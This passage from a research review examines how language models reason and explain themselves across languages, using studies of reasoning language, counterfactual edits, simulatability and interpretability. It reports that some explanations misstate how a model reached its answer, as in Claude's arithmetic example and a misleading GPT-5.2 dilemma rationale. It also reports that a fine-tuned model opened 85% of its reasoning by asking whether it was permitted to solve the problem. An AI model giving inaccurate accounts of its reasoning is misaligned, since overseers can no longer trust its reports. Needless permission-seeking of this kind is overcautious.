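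The Japanese figure is misleading because the team counted an answer as correct only if at least 90% of the text was in the requested language, and this model met that standard in only a quarter of its Japanese answers. But the loss is nearly as large without Japanese, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version, which met that standard at least 95% of the time in every language, lost 28.8 points on average.

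Smaller models had more trouble understanding the question. Qwen2.5-7B, which the team trained on English reasoning, solved 90.2% of an easier set of maths problems in English. When the questions were in Swahili, it solved 50.4% if it reasoned in English and 0.2% if it reasoned in Swahili.

On MMLU-ProX, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the 32-billion-parameter model did better on Chinese and French questions when it reasoned in those languages than when it reasoned in English. The English reasoning chains for these questions were about a quarter as long as those for the competition problems. Barua and colleagues suggest that models can reason well in languages other than English over short stretches but not over long ones. The two sets also differ in subject, so length may not be the only reason.

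The team also sorted the Llama model's wrong answers by their most serious mistake. Misunderstanding the problem accounted for about the same share of errors whether the model reasoned in English or in the question's language (about 34% in both cases for Latvian). The model got far more problems wrong when it reasoned in the question's language, so it also misunderstood more of them.

This sorting is observational, and each error got only one label. Competition problems also depend less than story problems on small words like "each". Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a model would have understood a question correctly had it reasoned in the original language. Saji and colleagues could test this by taking the questions marked as mistranslated and counting how many the model solved when it reasoned in the original language.

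### Questions written in the language itself

Almost all of these questions were first written in English, which may favour English reasoning. For *MultiNRC*, Fabbri, Mares and colleagues (2025) instead had native speakers write 1,055 questions in French, Spanish and Chinese, many of which depend on local customs or wordplay. They kept only questions that at least three of five leading models got wrong.

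Fabbri and colleagues gave 14 models three instructions. Averaged over the published scores, the models got 29.2% right when they explained their answer in the language of the question, 29.3% when they reasoned in English, and 28.0% when they wrote out an English translation before reasoning in English. The averages printed in the paper are about two points higher, but the differences are similar. Reasoning in English brought no overall gain on these questions. Adding the translation step lowered the scores of 12 of the 14 models compared with English reasoning alone, usually by less than two points. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that translation errors carried over into the answers. The instructions controlled only the visible text, and several of these models also do hidden reasoning in a language that users can't see.

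Some of the puns depend on sounds that would be lost in translation. The answer to one French question, for example, is that "marre tôt" (fed up early) sounds like "marteau" (hammer). Even so, asking for English reasoning changed average accuracy on wordplay by less than two points in each language, with a slight increase in Chinese. The original question was still in the prompt, so a model could quote the French words while reasoning in English.

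### Keeping the key words in Korean

Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, deliberately trained models to mix languages as they reason. The team noticed that models reasoning in English about Korean questions often mistranslated them, especially where the culture mattered, and could drift off topic as the errors built up. Reasoning in Korean avoided these problems, but the models reasoned less well.

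As a compromise, they had Qwen3-32B write example chains in English that keep names, quotations and key terms in Korean. They discarded any chain in which Korean characters made up less than 5% or more than 20% of the text. They then trained three versions each of two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and the Korean model Kanana-1.5-8B: one that reasons in English, one in Korean and one in the mixture. Each cell gives Gemma's score, then Kanana's.

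| Reasoning | Korean language and culture | Maths | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.3 / 66.2 | 48.1 / 60.5 | 52.2 / 64.0 |
| Korean | 40.6 / 67.2 | 25.6 / 31.8 | 42.5 / 53.4 |
| Mixed | 54.9 / 74.6 | 55.8 / 57.4 | 53.0 / 64.4 |

This experiment changed how the models were trained, and the mixture scored highest in five of the six comparisons. The gains are clearest on Korean language and culture, where keeping the original words should help most. On the exam questions, the mixture and English scored almost the same. The maths scores are consistent with a test of 129 problems. If that is the number, English was ahead by four problems on Kanana and the mixture was ahead by ten on Gemma. Each score comes from a single run.

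Son and colleagues say that the mixture keeps the reasoning faithful to the prompt. They mean that the reasoning preserves the question's meaning, not that it reflects the model's computation, and they measured neither. They didn't count mistranslations in the three versions, so the higher scores are only indirect evidence that the Korean words prevented mistranslation.

Mixing the languages may also help the reader. If the chain about the bank customer kept the Hindi phrase for "has not arrived", a clerk could look up that phrase or ask a colleague about it without having the whole message translated. He would still depend on the model to choose which words to keep.

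Training a model to reason entirely in its users' language doesn't guarantee better cultural understanding either. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), Jinnai trained a Japanese version of Qwen3-8B to reason only in Japanese. The resulting model scored lower than its starting model on everyday moral judgements from Japan (86.7% against 88.3%) and on a test of cultural bias. It also scored lower on moral scenarios collected from English speakers and translated into Japanese. Jinnai therefore suspects a general loss of social judgement rather than a specifically Japanese one, perhaps because the training consisted mostly of maths, coding and logic. After training, the model also opened 85% of its reasoning chains with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem, so even a chain in the user's own language can contain sentences that reveal little about how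 the model reached its answer.

### Agents that translate first

An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, often by calling tools such as a search engine. Its explanation includes the list of steps and the reasoning text, and a translation step can affect both. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) gave eight models the same tasks in up to 41 languages and compared the steps the models chose. The available steps were Search, Calc, Translate, Summarize and Finish. The tools didn't run, so the study covers what the models planned to do, not whether a translation was accurate.

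About 99% of the characters in the models' reasoning were ASCII, the basic set of unaccented Latin letters, digits and punctuation, even when the task was in Hindi, Tamil or Odia script. Every model that kept to the required format used the Translate tool more often than any other tool on each of the five public benchmarks.

To find out whether the steps depended on translating, Mukherjee and colleagues removed Translate from the list of tools in one experiment and made it the compulsory first step for non-English tasks in another. They measured how well two lists of steps agree as

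S = 2M / (|A| + |B|)

where |A| and |B| are the lengths of the lists and M is the number of steps that match in order. For example, "Translate, Search, Finish" and "Search, Finish" have two matching steps, so S = 4/5 = 0.8. Shorter lists tend to agree more, and removing a tool shortens them. The team therefore adjusted for length in two ways and counted a change on a benchmark only when both adjustments gave the same direction.

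| Model | Non-English runs that began with Translate | Benchmarks where agreement fell without Translate | Benchmarks where agreement rose with Translate compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 84% | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 81% | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70% | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Sarvam-M | 43% | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Removing the translation step made each of the three models that used it most behave less consistently across languages on most benchmarks. It had no clear effect on Sarvam-M, a model specialised for Indian languages that used the step much less. The results are weaker when all six benchmarks are combined, where only Gemma's agreement across languages fell under both adjustments for length. Before any adjustment, agreement rose in all four models.

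Part of the fall may also come from how agreement is measured. "Translate, Search, Finish" and "Translate, Calc, Finish" agree at 0.67. Removing the shared first step lowers the score to 0.5, even though the model does everything else exactly as before. Agreement also doesn't measure accuracy or faithfulness, so a model could behave less consistently without Translate and still explain each run just as well.

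The experiment removed only the tool, so it also left the English reasoning in place. In a separate test, the team instructed Gemma and Sarvam-M to write their thoughts in the language of the task. On tasks in non-Latin scripts, Gemma did so in 0.79% of runs and Sarvam-M in 0.08%. The team treats this as a failed intervention, since models that kept reasoning in English can't show how reasoning in Hindi would have affected their choices.

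Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that prompting can't stop a model from using English as an intermediate step. That holds for their instruction and the two models they tested, but most of the models in the moral-dilemma study reasoned in Chinese when told to. Barua and colleagues got nearly complete compliance from their 32-billion-parameter model by also writing the beginning of its reasoning. An auditor who wants an agent's log in Hindi may therefore have to write the log's first few words, and should then check whether the agent still takes the same steps.

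## Counterfactual examples written directly or by way of English

Suppose an engineer changes "the money has not arrived" to "the money has arrived" in a customer's Hindi message, and the bank's model sends it to a different queue. The altered message is a counterfactual example, a version of the input edited just enough to change the model's answer. It shows a detail the original decision depended on, and anyone can check this by running the model on the new text.

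In a programming example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The arithmetic was the same, so the names had caused the error.

Language models can also write counterfactual examples. For a Hindi input, a model can edit the Hindi directly, or edit an English version and translate the result into Hindi. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*.

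### Three steps and two routes

In the study, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-27B and Llama3.3-70B generated examples for two tasks. The task in XNLI, as in e-SNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The task in SIB200 is to identify which of seven topics, such as travel or health, a sentence belongs to. Each dataset has the same items in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili.

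The prompt has three steps: identify the words that determine the current label, find replacements that lead to a target label, and substitute them. Its worked example for SIB200 changes "The athlete set a new record in the marathon" (sports) to "The patient showed improvement in the rehabilitation" (health). This edit replaces almost every content word, so it reveals little about which words mattered.

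On the direct route, the model follows these steps in the target language. On the English route, it edits the English version of the item and then translates the result. All the prompts are in English, so even the direct route combines an English request with a Hindi text. The English route also starts from an English original, which doesn't exist for a bank customer's Hindi message.

The examples explain the decisions of mBERT, the older multilingual model, trained here for each task. The experiment therefore tests how well one model can change another's answers, and not how well a model knows its own reasons. The main measure is

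flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[M(x̃) ≠ M(x)]

where M is mBERT, x the original text and x̃ the edited one. Any new label counts, even if it isn't the target.

### Flips, edits and fluency by language

The table gives the score for the direct route, then for the English route. Each score is an average of the published figures for the three writing models. Similarity is a multilingual model's score for how close the edited text is to the original, and a higher score means a smaller edit. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model, and a lower score should mean more fluent text.

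| Task and language | Flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Arabic | 40% → 44% | 0.86 → 0.69 | 37 → 109 |
| XNLI, German | 42% → 45% | 0.87 → 0.77 | 33 → 62 |
| XNLI, Spanish | 45% → 46% | 0.87 → 0.77 | 31 → 52 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 39% → 43% | 0.86 → 0.69 | 10 → 7 |
| XNLI, Swahili | 36% → 44% | 0.89 → 0.32 | 23 → 41 |
| SIB200, Arabic | 89% → 88% | 0.56 → 0.58 | 95 → 36 |
| SIB200, German | 78% → 90% | 0.71 → 0.64 | 34 → 33 |
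| SIB200, Spanish | 79% → 85% | 0.71 → 0.64 | 29 → 27 |
| SIB200, Hindi | 85% → 88% | 0.69 → 0.57 | 5 → 6 |
| SIB200, Swahili | 88% → 88% | 0.79 → 0.26 | 18 → 25 |

Counterfactual examples written in English and then translated change more labels than those written directly in the target language in 22 of the 30 combinations of model, task and language. The average gain is 4 percentage points on each task. The translated examples still flip slightly fewer labels than their English originals, whose flip rates reach 47% on XNLI and 89% on SIB200.

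It does worse on edit size, with lower similarity in 28 of the 30 combinations. The Swahili scores probably exaggerate the difference. The similarity model places even unedited Swahili sentences far from their counterparts in other languages, so it may give a reworded Swahili sentence a low score even when the meaning is the same.

The results for fluency are mixed. Wang and colleagues report that going through English lowers fluency by 38% on average, but on SIB200 the two larger models wrote more fluent text that way in all five languages. The Hindi perplexities are hard to interpret. Unedited Hindi sentences in SIB200 have a perplexity of 42 and edited ones about 5, and better writing is unlikely to explain that drop.

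### Translations that flip labels without keeping the meaning

To check the translations, two native speakers per language rated ten translated examples from each model and task on a scale from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (all meaning preserved). Gemma and Llama scored between 70 and 99 in every language. Qwen scored 24 for Hindi on XNLI, and 11 and 8 for Swahili on the two tasks.

The team also translated the translations back into English and compared the results automatically with the English examples. On XCOMET, a learned measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1, German and Spanish scored about 0.7 and the other languages between 0.42 and 0.64. The published scores on a second measure, chrF, are unusable for SIB200. Each one corresponds to a whole number of sentences out of 204, the apparent size of the test set, so the column probably contains some other statistic.

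Translation quality barely predicted how much the English route helped, with a rank correlation of 0.27 for automatic quality scores and 0.07 for human ones. Wang and colleagues infer that the quality of the English edit matters most. But Qwen's Swahili translations on SIB200, which preserved almost no meaning, flipped 93% of labels, compared with 85% for its direct Swahili edits. We can't tell from these flips which detail of the original mattered, because most of the original is gone.

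Translating the *unedited* English items and counting how many labels change would separate the two causes, but the paper reports no such control. Translation alone could change some labels because it replaces the dataset's wording throughout. mBERT also classified only 38% of the Arabic SIB200 sentences correctly, so a high flip rate in Arabic may partly reflect unstable labels.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO*, found a similar pattern when models explained their own decisions. They tested four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters in seven languages. Going through English flipped more labels than editing the text directly, but it often took more edits than the original text had characters. The researchers read the examples and found that most of the extra edits came from translation rather than meaningful changes.

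### Large edits and small ones

A larger edit changes a label more easily but is less informative about what mattered to the model's answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured this in English, using records simple enough that they could find the smallest successful edit by trying every possible record. When the task was to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, seven models' edits changed the answer 97% of the time if the prompt didn't mention the size of the edit, and 36% of the time if it asked for the smallest one.

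An example with house prices shows why the first kind of success means little. When OpenAI's o3 was asked how a house would have to differ to cost more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it described the largest house the data allowed. A buyer would learn that bigger houses cost more, but not how big a house must be for the model to price it above $1.5 million.

A prompt can also make edits look better without making them more effective. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models on English texts. Telling a model to identify the key words before editing made its edits smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked, but the edits changed the model's own label less often. The three-step prompt begins with a similar instruction. The share of edits that changed the label rose by about 12 percentage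 points with each doubling in model size.

When models edited the text directly, they returned it unchanged in 6.7% of cases on SIB200 and sometimes wrote English when the prompt asked for Arabic or Swahili. Their edits also differed between languages. To turn a sentence about the footballer Vidal joining Barcelona into one about travel, they replaced "joined" with words for travelling or visiting in English, German and Spanish. The Arabic version added a mention of Dubai, and the Swahili version kept the sporting phrase about three seasons.

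When explaining one decision, it is still better to start by writing the counterfactual directly in the customer's language, because this leaves more of the original text unchanged. An auditor could have the model edit the Hindi, test the edited Hindi, and then translate only the changed words for the clerk. Testing an English version would show how the model handles English rather than how it handled the customer's Hindi.

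Both methods produce text in the input language, so comparing them gives only indirect evidence about English explanations. The comparison also doesn't test explanations written in free prose.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Simulatability tests whether a prose explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to other inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) requires that the explanation let a reader infer answers to inputs they haven't seen, and that those inferences match what the model does.

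A correct prediction may owe nothing to the explanation, though. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) points out that the reader may have guessed the answer from the input alone, or the explanation may simply have stated it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* deals with the first problem by having each predictor, a second language model, guess twice. The predictor always sees the original question, the first model's answer to it and an altered question, but it sees the explanation only for the second guess. The explanation's score is

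normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is 10/30, so the explanation has removed a third of the errors.

The researchers turned records about patients, employees, bank customers and others into short English descriptions, and added moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Each altered question was another case from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions and averaged the guesses of five predictors.

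Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This is a normalised gain of 11 to 37%, so the best models' explanations corrected roughly a third of wrong predictions. The gain varied by subject, from 6% on the moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

The share of explanations that misled all five predictors ranged from about 6% for the best models to 15% for the smallest. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

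A model's own explanations helped slightly more than another model's. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other families, so most of the benefit came from reasoning that another capable model could supply. A high score in English or Hindi would therefore not by itself show that the explanation reflects the model's computation.

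### Weak points of the test

Predictors can also ignore explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave predictors sets of texts on which the model being explained was right half the time, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, predictors scored above 70% from the task description and label names alone, and explanations changed few of their guesses. When the label names were hidden, explanations scored well only because they revealed which label was which.

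The type of explanation also makes a large difference. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested three models on questions about English Wikipedia passages. Explanations written after the answer raised the predictor's exact-match accuracy by 3 to 4 points, while chains of thought raised it by 18 to 24. A comparison of languages must therefore use the same type of explanation in both.

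### How the test could run on a Hindi message

Banerjee and colleagues varied only the explanation language in a deletion test, but no published simulatability test found so far has done so. A test on the bank's messages could run as follows:

1. The model sorts a Hindi message into a queue without being asked for an explanation. Researchers keep that answer fixed and ask for an explanation in Hindi and another in English, with the same length limit.
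2. Hindi speakers write altered versions of the message. In one the money arrives late, in another it never leaves the account, and in a third only the amount changes. The model sorts each version several times, again with no mention of an explanation.
3. Several predictors guess the queue for each altered version with no explanation, with the Hindi one and with the English one.

Suppose the Hindi explanation includes the detail that the money left the account and never arrived, while the English one is just "transaction failed". Only the Hindi explanation gives a predictor a reason to expect the model to choose a different queue if the money arrives late instead. If the model does change the queue, the English explanation left out a detail that affected the model's choice.

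A predictor that reads English better than Hindi would favour the English explanations for the wrong reason. To separate writing from reading, the researchers could translate each explanation into the other language and test all four versions:

| | Predictor reads Hindi | Predictor reads English |
|---|---|---|
| Model explained in Hindi | original | translation |
| Model explained in English | translation | original |

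If explanations first written in English do worse in both columns, the model probably left out information when it wrote in English. If both rows do better in the right-hand column, the predictor reads English better. Bilingual people should check the translations, since a translator could add or lose details.

The altered messages should include many that the model sorts wrongly, so that a predictor can't succeed just by sorting them correctly. The test should also include explanations by another model that chose the same queue. If using English lowers the predictor's accuracy as much with those explanations as with the model's own, the drop probably has little to do with self-knowledge.

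The test would need many messages. If exactly one of the two explanations, Hindi or English, led to a correct prediction on 15% of 1,000 independent altered messages, the standard error of the gap in accuracy would be about 1.2 percentage points. A 3-point gap would then be distinguishable from chance, but with 200 messages it would not.

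## Whether a model's middle layers work in English

Another argument for English explanations is based on what happens inside a model. Large models learn mostly from English text, and when researchers inspect a model's internal states during a task in French or Chinese, they often find states close to those for English words. The argument is that if a model handles a Hindi message in something close to English, an English explanation should be nearer to its computation, because a Hindi one needs an extra translation step.

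A stronger version of this idea appeared in an Estonian news report, which said that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) quote the report in *Do Llamas Work in English?* and set out to test the idea, which to their knowledge nobody had done before.

### Decoding the middle layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, its state. Dozens of layers update this state one after another. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state of the final token by a fixed matrix U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does the same with a state from a middle layer.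 If h⁽ʲ⁾ is the state after layer j and z the list of scores, then

z = U h⁽ʲ⁾

P(next token is t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

where the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. The result is the word the model would most likely produce if it stopped at layer j.

In the paper's main example, a prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and ends with "fleur" and an open quotation mark where the Chinese word should go. After the last layer, Llama-2-7B correctly ranks 花 first. In the middle layers, the logit lens gives "flower", although the prompt contains no English.

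Llama-2 suits the question because English makes up 89.7% of its training text and Chinese only 0.13%. The team tested versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on three tasks: translating a word, repeating it, and filling a gap in a sentence. They chose 139 words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so the logit lens gives the probability of each version directly. When the largest version translated into Chinese, its 80 layers fell into three stretches:

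| Layers | What the logit lens gives |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | almost equal probabilities for all 32,000 tokens |
| 41–70 | mainly the English word |
| 71–80 | mainly the Chinese word |

Wendler and colleagues also measured how closely each state lines up with the model's word vectors (the rows of U), on a scale where a typical word vector scores 100%. Alignment was about 20% until layer 70 and rose to only 30% by the end, so most of a middle-layer state has little to do with the next word. That part may hold the context, the target language or intermediate results, which the logit lens can't show because they don't affect its word scores. Wendler and colleagues don't conclude that the model translates into English and works from the translation.

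In their interpretation, the middle layers work with concepts, and these concepts lie closer to English words because the model saw so much English in training. If so, the model uses English as a pivot for meaning without putting the text into English words.

The model's vocabulary may also explain part of the effect. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose as early as that of its English equivalent. In German, French and Russian, the English word's probability rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones, so the detour through English may be weaker when the word to be produced is a single token.

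### Which words and which models lean toward English

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied free text rather than single words. They gave Llama-3.1-70B the opening of a French sentence about a boat, and it continued with text about a calm lake. English equivalents appeared in the middle layers before the model produced "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not before it produced small grammatical words such as "du" and "le".

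They then had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared among the words decoded from the inner layers. It often did for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya it rarely did for prepositions and articles. The Mandarin figures are the easiest to interpret because Mandarin words are never written the same way as their English equivalents, as the Dutch word "water" is.

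| Model | Languages in its training | Mandarin words with an English step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

The share falls as the number of training languages rises. Aya has the lowest share although it is half the size of Llama, which counts against Schut and colleagues' suggestion that smaller models may rely more on English.

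Schut and colleagues also tested whether the English lean affects what a model writes. Using a method called steering, they computed the difference between a model's states for sentences about a topic and its states for other sentences, then added that difference to the states while the model wrote about something else. Differences computed from English sentences brought the topic into French, German, Dutch or Mandarin text more reliably than differences computed from sentences in the target language. They argue that all languages should work equally well if the models' concepts were universal. However, English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of the topic in a model that handles English best, even if every language shares the same concepts.

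Using the lens differently can reverse the result for the same model. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models multiple-choice questions in many languages. At every fourth layer, they compared the probability of the answers in the question's language with that of the same answers in English. The smaller models favoured English in the middle layers. But Gemma-2-27B, which had the largest English share in the table above, favoured the question's language from layer 22 onward.

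The two results are compatible. Schut and colleagues counted a word if its English equivalent appeared at all, while Lim and colleagues compared total probabilities. An English word can appear briefly even when the other language has more total probability, so the same model can count as working in English by one measure and not by the other.

Lim and colleagues found that answers decoded in English were generally more accurate and more stable than answers decoded in the question's language. Steering the states toward those for English questions improved the smaller models' accuracy, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it. These steering results are better evidence than the lens alone that the English-leaning states contribute to the answer, at least in small models.

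Which language dominates inside a model depends on its training. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on word translation. English dominated most layers in Llama 3.1, while Chinese dominated most layers in a version of Llama-2 adapted to Chinese. In Aya-23, several languages were active at once, including Japanese during translation from English into Chinese, but English was still the strongest. The curves they show come from that English-to-Chinese task, so some of the English could be left over from the prompt. But all three models had the same prompts, so the prompt alone can't explain the differences between them.

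*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares several methods of estimating a model's internal language. For a given model and method, the estimates changed little with the topic of the prompts or the list of candidate languages. How they changed from layer to layer could differ substantially between models, so a result for Llama is weak evidence of how Qwen would handle the same message.

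### Concepts that languages share

The logit lens only observes a state. To find out what a state does, researchers use activation patching, which copies a state from one run of a model into another and checks how the output changes. In symbols,

h⁽ʲ⁾(target prompt) ← h⁽ʲ⁾(source prompt)

where h⁽ʲ⁾ is the state of a chosen token after layer j. The model then completes the target prompt as usual, with the copied state in place of its own.

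Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used this to separate the language of a word from its meaning. Their source prompt asked Llama-2-7B to translate "book" from German into Italian, and their target prompt asked for "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the state of the last token, one layer at a time:

| Layer of the copied state | Most probable answer to the target prompt |
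|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese, as without the patch |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In layers 12 to 16, the copied state changes the output language but not the meaning. The model therefore determines the output language before it determines which word to write.

This result fits two accounts. The model might use one concept for every language and convert it to Italian at the end, or it might use a German concept and translate it into Italian. To decide between them, the team took prompts with the same word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and averaged the states at that word. They then put the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each language had its own version of the concept, the model shouldn't be able to use the average. Instead, the correct Chinese word became more likely than with a state from a single language. The same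 improvement appeared in Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 1.5, Aya 23 and the largest Llama-2.

This is strong evidence that the languages share a representation of such words, but not that the representation is neutral. If the German and Russian states each combine a common concept with something specific to the language, averaging them would strengthen the common concept whether or not it lies near the English word "book". The result is therefore compatible with Wendler and colleagues' reading that the shared concepts are biased toward English. The experiment also covers only simple concepts. Dumas and colleagues note that they didn't study words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

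Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They approximated parts of it with millions of "features", units that often respond to one recognisable concept, and traced which features led to an answer. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

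Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness in all three languages, and other features tracked which language to answer in. Of the 27 features the team grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. The replacement worked only at several times its normal strength.

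Claude's shared features for largeness still had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their French or Chinese equivalents, which depended more on additional language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output. They caution that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

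Anthropic's summary for general readers adds that larger models share more of this circuitry between languages, whereas Lim and colleagues found that larger models move away from the shared space. Despite the apparent conflict, both findings could be true, because Anthropic counted features that are active in several languages, while Lim and colleagues checked which language's words a state lies nearest to. A model could use the same features for Hindi and English and still produce states that lie nearer to Hindi words in its later layers.

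### Sharing without any English

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the English share from 90% down to 20%. They trained another model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. They then broke each model's computation into features with a cross-layer transcoder, the same kind of tool that Lindsey and colleagues used.

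To measure how multilingual a feature is, let p_l be the share of its activity that falls in language l. The score is the entropy

H = −Σ_l p_l log p_l

scaled to run from 0, for a feature active in a single language, to 1, for a feature equally active in all five.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again toward the end, whatever the share of English in their training data. The model trained without English had the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6, so shared middle layers don't require English. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.2-1B, which the team didn't train. It was absent in the 4-layer models, so some depth may be necessary.

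Increasing the share of English in the training text raised the overlap between other languages' features and English features from 77% to 84%. Harrasse and colleagues accept that a model trained mainly on English may still align with English.

The two accounts therefore conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Multilingual models generally seem to share representations between languages, while how close those representations are to English words varies with the model and its training data. The main disagreement is over the steering results, which Schut and colleagues take as evidence against a universal concept space. They suggest that their free-text tasks may bring out different behaviour from the earlier single-word tasks, or that a model may contain a shared concept without using it when it writes.

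### An English default before the content

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching to find where language and content enter the computation. They took a sentence that a model translates badly in one direction and well in another, for example badly from Kashmiri to Chinese but well from Hindi to English. They copied the last token's state from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time, and let the model write its translation.

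The copied state could bring along the language, the content or both. To tell these apart, Qian and Scherrer compared four versions of it:

- the state from the same sentence
- the state from a different sentence
- the average over all the good runs
- the average difference between good and bad runs, added to the existing state

Only the same sentence's own state carries that sentence's content.

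In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, patching did little before layer 15. The output switched to English between layers 15 and 16, and it made almost no difference which sentence the state came from. Qian and Scherrer scored the output's overlap with the correct English translation on a 100-point scale. Compared with the unpatched run, the same sentence's state raised this score by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 at layer 16, while a different sentence's state raised it by 7.8 and 28.5. At layer 17, the same sentence's state raised the score more, by 36.1 points compared with 31.8.

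The content also arrived at layer 17 in a reading test with four possible answers. Copying the state from the same question raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. A state from another question left it at about 26%, close to chance. Languages other than English and a few other well-resourced ones with Latin script mostly took hold only around layers 22 to 24. The order was the same in two other models:

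| Model | Switch to English | Content | Specific other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama the change was gradual, so its stages are less distinct.

In the pairs that produced the switch, the good run's prompt had asked for English, so the patch shows that a request for English takes effect early and independently of the sentence. It doesn't show that English is a "default" in the sense that a model asked for Chinese heads toward English first.

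The logit lens on unpatched runs gives better evidence for a default. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, Qian and Scherrer added up the probabilities of English function words such as articles and prepositions. The total was 0.012 at layer 16, rose to 0.47 at layer 22 and fell to 0.03 by layer 33. But the text to translate and the five example sentences before it were in English, which may have raised the 0.47 figure. The same measurement on a Hindi-to-Nynorsk prompt would show how much of it is a default.

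The result also seems at odds with Schut and colleagues' finding that function words rarely pass through English, but both can be true because the studies measured different things. Schut and colleagues checked whether a given French "du" or "le" had an English equivalent in the layers beneath it. Qian and Scherrer measured the total for English function words at the start of a translation, whatever word came next. A model can favour English in general at that point without deriving each Norwegian article from an English one.

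### From the middle layers to the explanation

Suppose the bank's model does lean toward English when it reads a Hindi message. This would favour English explanations only if the lean reflected something about the content of the computation and the model could report that content better in English.

There is little evidence about what the middle-layer states contain. A state that decodes as "flower" lies nearer to that token than to 花, but most of the state doesn't affect the choice of word. That part may contain distinctions that no single English word expresses. An English description of such a state is convenient, but it can leave out as much as a Hindi one. If researchers fit a tool to text, its descriptions can also depend on which text they used.

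The link between the computation and the report is even weaker. When a model writes a rationale after its answer, it runs all its layers again for each token. These new runs can use states from earlier in the text, but nothing ensures that the rationale describes those states.

In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, the other worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked in English how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The explanation didn't match the computation even though the input, answer and explanation were all in English, so working in English is not enough to make an explanation accurate. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model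 learns to add and learns to explain by separate processes.

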